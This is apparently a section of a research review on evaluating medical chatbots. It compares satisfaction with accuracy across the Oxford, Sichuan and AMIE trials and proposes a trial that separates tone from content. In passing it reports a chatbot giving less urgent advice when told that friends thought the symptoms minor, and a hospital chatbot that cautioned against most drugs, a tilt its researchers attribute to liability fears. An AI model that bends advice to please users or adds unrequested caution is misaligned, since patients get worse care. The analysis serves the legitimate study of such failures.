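The same weighting can be applied to errors in answers that users liked. If a mild error counts as 1, a moderate one as 3 and a severe one as 10, Tool A's 20 errors (5 mild, 5 moderate and 10 severe) total 120, while Tool B's 96 (90 mild and 6 moderate) total 108. Tool A made far fewer of these errors, but they were slightly more harmful in total.

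The result depends on the weights. If a severe error counted as 5 instead of 10, Tool A's total would fall to 70, and Tool A would look safer than Tool B. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the results and publish the number of errors at each level so that others can apply different weights.

Averaging satisfaction and accuracy into a single score would hide differences in accuracy. Two tools that each satisfied users with 80% of their answers and were correct 90% of the time would both score 85%. A third tool that satisfied users 90% of the time and was correct 80% of the time would also score 85%, despite making twice as many errors.

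Combining aspects of accuracy can hide a similar loss. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, rewrote patients' questions as neutral medical descriptions and asked models for possible diagnoses. Judged against reference lists that other models had produced, answers to the rewritten questions contained a larger share of plausible diagnoses than answers to the originals, but covered fewer of the most likely and most dangerous ones. A score based only on plausibility would have improved even though the models were more likely to omit a condition that a doctor urgently needed to rule out.

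## Trials in which patients use the chatbot

Rubrics and votes are ways to judge answers to questions that someone has already written. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the reply and act on it, and a chatbot that gives good answers may not help if any of these steps goes wrong. Researchers have examined people's own conversations with chatbots in an online trial in Britain, a field experiment in a Chinese hospital, and a series of studies of a Google system called AMIE.

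### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

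The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

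| Model | Model alone | In the conversation with a user | In the user's final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

People who used a chatbot were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who didn't. The control group's odds were 1.76 times as high, but by a rough calculation, fewer than half of that group named a relevant condition.

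The models were much less reliable at choosing the right action than at naming conditions. When tested alone, they chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants with a chatbot chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the information got lost

On average, the success rate was about 26 points lower in the conversation than when the model worked alone, and at least another 34 points lower in the user's answer. The larger loss therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

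Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to explain the first loss. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss.

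In the most alarming example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail about the sudden onset helps explain the difference, but it doesn't excuse the second answer, because the remaining symptoms could have meant meningitis.

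The second loss seems to come from how the chatbots presented their suggestions. They offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. Two users cited the chatbot's manner as one reason for their choice, and one of them wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

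Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer needed only one match, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances to be right than a person who listed one. This can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine, since the researchers scored both groups in the same way.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on where and when to seek care, describes a problem that could contribute to the second loss. A long reply may mix home remedies, emergency warnings and further questions, all medically relevant, and leave a lay reader unsure what to do now. Readers might still rate such a reply highly for its detail.

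### What users thought of the chatbots

After the scenarios, Bean and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. People who had used GPT-4o were significantly more likely than the control group to say they would, even though they had chosen the right action no more often and had named relevant conditions less often. Users of Llama 3 and Command R+ didn't differ from the control group on this question.

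Participants didn't know which model they had, so GPT-4o's reputation can't explain its better result. They may have liked something about its replies, but the trial didn't measure what. Participants reported their willingness to recommend chatbots in general, rather than their satisfaction with a particular answer, and the control group hadn't used a chatbot in the trial. Still, this randomised trial is evidence that using a medical chatbot can improve people's opinion of it without improving their decisions.

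### Whether the result still holds

All three models date from 2024, and current ones have much more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle in this trial. For several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Tests with simulated patients didn't reveal the problem either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its success in a scenario was unrelated to how real people did in the same scenario. Manoranjan's team also had a model play the patient in its tests of sycophancy, so those results call for caution. Real patients may give up sooner, or leave out a symptom that would have kept the model from making a mistake.

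*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip the stage at which patients put their problem into words. Newer products can fail even when a test skips this stage. In an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues that both this paper and *CARE-Bench* cite, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In borderline cases, its advice was far more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7), usually towards less urgent care, when it was told that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor.

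### A chatbot before the appointment

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied real patients, whereas the Oxford participants were acting out a scenario. The experiment took place at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The researchers randomly chose 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients there during the experiment. A random selection of the patients who booked online with these doctors received a link to a chatbot, usually about a day before the visit. Patients of the other 62 doctors never got a link, so the researchers could check whether the 117 doctors changed how they treated all their patients, including those without a link.

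The chatbot asked patients about their symptoms and gave general medical information. Chen and colleagues didn't intend the chatbot to steer patients towards any treatment, but its advice was clearly slanted. They used GPT-4o to classify what the chatbot wrote about tests and drugs in 1,192 exchanges.

| Subject | Recommended without a caution | Included a caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.3% |
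| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Other drugs | 19.1% | 69.7% |

The chatbot usually brought these subjects up itself. Patients mentioned other drugs in 11.4% of exchanges, and the chatbot did so in 58.9%.

The researchers attribute the tilt to developers' fear of legal liability, because a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. When they sent the same messages to six well-known models, all six recommended tests freely, but how often they recommended drugs without a caution ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers think these rates wouldn't vary so much if the models reflected the medical evidence neutrally. But the models could also differ in how well they reflect the evidence, and caution about drugs is reasonable for a program that can't examine the patient.

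### What happened to care

The analysis covers 11,666 visits to the doctors whose patients could get a link. Offering patients the chatbot lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%. Prescriptions for antibiotics fell by 1.5 points and for traditional Chinese medicine by 2.2. The share of visits with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending didn't change significantly.

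Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link. If the offer made no difference to those who ignored it, the whole effect came from those who used it:

$$\text{effect of use on prescriptions} = \frac{-4.6}{0.171} \approx -27 \text{ points}$$

That is a remarkably large effect, given that 81.5% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. It is more believable because it was larger among doctors who said that patients' outside knowledge was very helpful. The offer reduced their prescriptions by about 10 points, compared with 3.5 among the rest. Doctors treated their patients who got no link as before, and didn't change their habits after the experiment.

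Nobody judged whether the missing prescriptions should have been written. Antibiotics are often overused in China, so many of the changes probably brought care closer to guidelines, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. The researchers could check for harm only by looking at return visits to the same hospital within two weeks. These fell slightly, by 1.2 points, but the figure excludes any patients who got worse and went elsewhere.

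### Why satisfaction with the visit may have fallen

Among patients who answered a survey, 83.3% of those offered the chatbot were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% in each of the other two groups. Fewer of them planned to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5% against 90%), but according to hospital records, they bought their prescribed drugs and completed their tests about as often as other patients.

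Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that access to the chatbot reduced satisfaction, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, satisfaction was 3.2 points lower among patients offered the chatbot (95% confidence interval from about 7 points lower to 1 point higher). Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those offered the chatbot answered less often (11.0%) than the same doctors' other patients (13.5%). If respondents used the chatbot at the same rate as everyone else offered it, a 3.2-point fall across that group would mean a fall of almost 19 points among users, which is hard to believe.

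If the fall is real, one possible reason is that the chatbot raised patients' expectations. A patient who has just received a personal explanation from a chatbot may arrive with more questions than the doctor can answer in a consultation, which lasts about nine minutes at this hospital. Of the chatbot users who answered the survey, 84% called it very helpful, so the doctor may have seemed worse by comparison. The researchers also suggest that doctors may be less polite to patients who seem knowledgeable, as an earlier study in China found.

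Disagreement between the chatbot and the doctor would explain the results at least as well. If the chatbot warns a patient about antibiotics and the doctor then prescribes one, the patient has a reason to be less satisfied and less willing to follow the advice. Some patients may also have been less satisfied because they didn't get a drug. In the American online consultations that Martinez and colleagues studied, top ratings were 19 percentage points less common when patients got no drug than when they got an antibiotic. A gap of that size, applied to the 4.6% of visits that no longer ended in a prescription, would lower satisfaction by 0.9 points, or about a quarter of the difference.

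The researchers could have tested these explanations by asking patients before the visit what they hoped to discuss and receive, and afterwards whether the doctor had contradicted the chatbot. Raised expectations should lower satisfaction most among patients whose questions went unanswered, while disagreement should lower it most among those whose doctor contradicted the chatbot.

Doctors had a more favourable impression. Of those whose patients had access, 24.8% (27 of 109) said that patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% (12 of 62) of the other doctors. They also reported better understanding and smoother communication, but said patients were less willing to follow advice. These gaps are small for a survey of 171 doctors, and the first could easily be due to chance. In the group with access, patients had used the chatbot before only about 9% of visits, so it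 would have had to make a big difference to change a doctor's impression of patients in general.

Patients liked the chatbot but were, if anything, slightly less pleased with the doctor. A developer who collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have missed any effect on the visit.

### Two sets of raters for one consultation

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system built to question a patient and suggest diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios. Patient-actors, people trained to play patients in medical exams, held text chats with both without knowing which was which. The actors and specialist doctors then separately rated the conversations.

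Specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and actors did on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate. The two groups' agreement suggests that a chatbot can both please patients and diagnose them correctly. But these results are averages across all the scenarios, so they don't show whether the actors liked AMIE when its diagnosis was wrong.

The conditions also favoured AMIE. The doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat, and AMIE wrote more than they did, which may have helped its ratings, as length did with the orthodontists. The actors had learned their symptoms from a script, so the study largely avoided the problem the Oxford participants had. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' conversations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own conversations. So its advantage came from interpreting the information,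 and it was no better than the doctors at getting it from patients.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE by video call, a more familiar setting for the doctors. Fifteen actors played out 100 scenarios with AMIE and with ten doctors, and 20 other doctors evaluated the recordings. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the doctors. On checklists written for each case, AMIE scored 83% and the doctors 68%. The evaluators and the actors no longer agreed about bedside manner.

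| Quality | Doctors who evaluated the recording | Actors who took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | AMIE higher, 82% to 71% | No significant difference |
| Building a relationship | AMIE higher, 80% to 69% | Doctors slightly ahead, not significantly |

The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. Some found the doctors' conversation more natural, and the doctors might have done better if the researchers hadn't told them to keep their cameras off. Here too, clinicians were poor judges of how a consultation felt to the person in it, as Salmi's team had found with a single patient.

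The same actors also used AMIE by text chat. They felt more fully understood on video (90%, against 81% by text), but its diagnoses were about equally accurate either way. So changing how people talk to a system can raise satisfaction without making its diagnoses more accurate. Video changed more than the style of conversation, though, because it also let AMIE see a patient move a painful arm.

The video version of AMIE also suggests that more careful reasoning doesn't have to cause the kind of delay that lowered satisfaction in the dry-eye study. One part of the system talks to the patient while two others work in the background, planning the consultation and examining the video. This version took 2.6 seconds to reply on average, compared with 21.4 seconds for an earlier system that ran its steps in sequence. In simulated consultations, the full system scored 87%, compared with 71% for the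 talking part alone.

### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a text version of AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and listed possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent the conversation to the doctor who would see the patient. A second doctor watched every chat live and could stop it.

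Most patients rated the conversation favourably on nearly every question. They were more often neutral about whether AMIE was honest and trustworthy and whether it would keep their information confidential. Clinicians who read the transcripts tended to rate the conversations higher than the patients did. Several doctors said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared, and the doctors in Sichuan had said something similar.

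Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions searched the patients' records for the final diagnosis. Of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had put that diagnosis first for 56%, among its top three for about 75% and on its list for 90%. Other doctors, who didn't know the source, rated AMIE's lists and treatment plans similar in quality to those of the patients' own doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective.

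The eight-week check is a better standard than a script, but it isn't fully independent of AMIE. For 52 patients, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement because no test confirmed it. The clinic had also sent AMIE's list to the doctor before the visit. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE would get credit for a diagnosis it had suggested.

Patients rated their satisfaction after the supervising doctor had talked to them and corrected any errors, so the ratings may partly reflect the reassurance of that talk. The study had no comparison group. Patients also didn't see AMIE's treatment plans, so the ratings can't measure how they would have reacted to unwelcome advice.

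The supervisors never had to stop a chat, though they stepped in with a clarification or correction on three occasions. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as 3%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/100} = 0.03$$

About 3% is the highest stop rate at which a run of 100 chats without a stop would still happen 5% of the time. The rate could be higher for other patients, because the clinic had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

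Brodeur and colleagues have both a rating and a later diagnosis for most of these patients, so they could calculate the error rate among well-rated conversations. This isn't possible for real illness in any of the other trials. The estimate would be rough because only ten patients had a diagnosis that was missing from the list.

### What each trial could detect

| Trial | Who gave an opinion, and when | What counted as correct | How harm could show up |
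| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public, after the scenarios | Action and conditions that doctors had agreed on | Underestimated urgency, in imagined cases |
| Chen and colleagues | Patients, within a day of the visit | No standard | Return visits to the same hospital |
| Tu and colleagues, Nagda and colleagues | Actors, after each consultation | Diagnosis written into the scenario | Experts' ratings only |
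| Brodeur and colleagues | Patients, after the chat and a doctor's debriefing | Diagnosis in the records after eight weeks | A supervisor's decision to stop the chat |

In every trial, people gave their opinion of the advice before they could know whether it was right. This timing matters because Warren's participants changed their ratings substantially once they learned whether the chatbot had been correct. A patient who was satisfied at first might feel differently after ending up in the emergency room a few days later.

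Two of the trials, Oxford and Sichuan, randomised access to a chatbot, so they show the effect of having access. None of the trials randomised the chatbot's style, so they cannot show whether a warmer or more confident chatbot would have pleased people more or led them to worse decisions.

### A trial that separates style from content

A better trial would keep the medical content the same and randomly assign a warm or plain tone. One model could produce the advice and a second could word it in the assigned tone, much as AMIE separates planning from talking. The researchers would then check that both versions contained the same facts, since Luo's team found that models often add or drop facts when they edit for empathy.

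Keeping the content the same while varying the tone is harder in a conversation than in a single answer. A patient may tell a friendly chatbot about a symptom they wouldn't mention to a curt one, and the right advice would then differ. Researchers could handle this with two experiments. In the first, every patient would have the same kind of conversation, and only the tone of the final advice would vary. In the second, the tone would vary from the start, and the result would include any effect on what patients disclosed.

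They would need to measure four outcomes for each person:

- Satisfaction, with the chatbot and with any later visit separately, straight after the chat and again a few weeks later.
- Understanding, by asking people to write down what they will do next and what would make them go to hospital.
- Action, from records of whether they sought care, and how soon.
- Correctness, from clinicians who judge both the advice and the action without knowing which style the person saw.

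The second outcome would have directly shown the larger loss in the Oxford trial. The first and last outcomes together would give the error rate among well-rated answers for each style.

Researchers can't ethically give real patients advice they know to be wrong. To learn whether a warm tone makes people less likely to notice mistakes, they would have to put errors in advice about imagined scenarios like those in the Oxford trial. In a trial with real patients, a clinician would check the advice first, as clinicians do with drafted replies to messages, and the trial would test whether style changes what people do with correct advice.

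Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a share *p*₁ to a share *p*₂ at the usual threshold, each group needs about

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. The first two starting points below are close to the results from Oxford and Sichuan, and the third is invented.

| Outcome | Change to detect | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
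| Chose the right action | 43% to 50% | 800 |
| Very satisfied with the visit | 86% to 83% | 2,300 |
| Dangerously delayed seeking care | 2% to 3% | 3,800 |

The Sichuan survey had 640 responses from patients who were offered the chatbot and 789 from patients who saw the same doctors but weren't offered it, far too few to reliably detect a 3-point difference in satisfaction. Serious harm is rare, so a trial big enough to show that people prefer a style of answer could easily be too small to show that it's safe.
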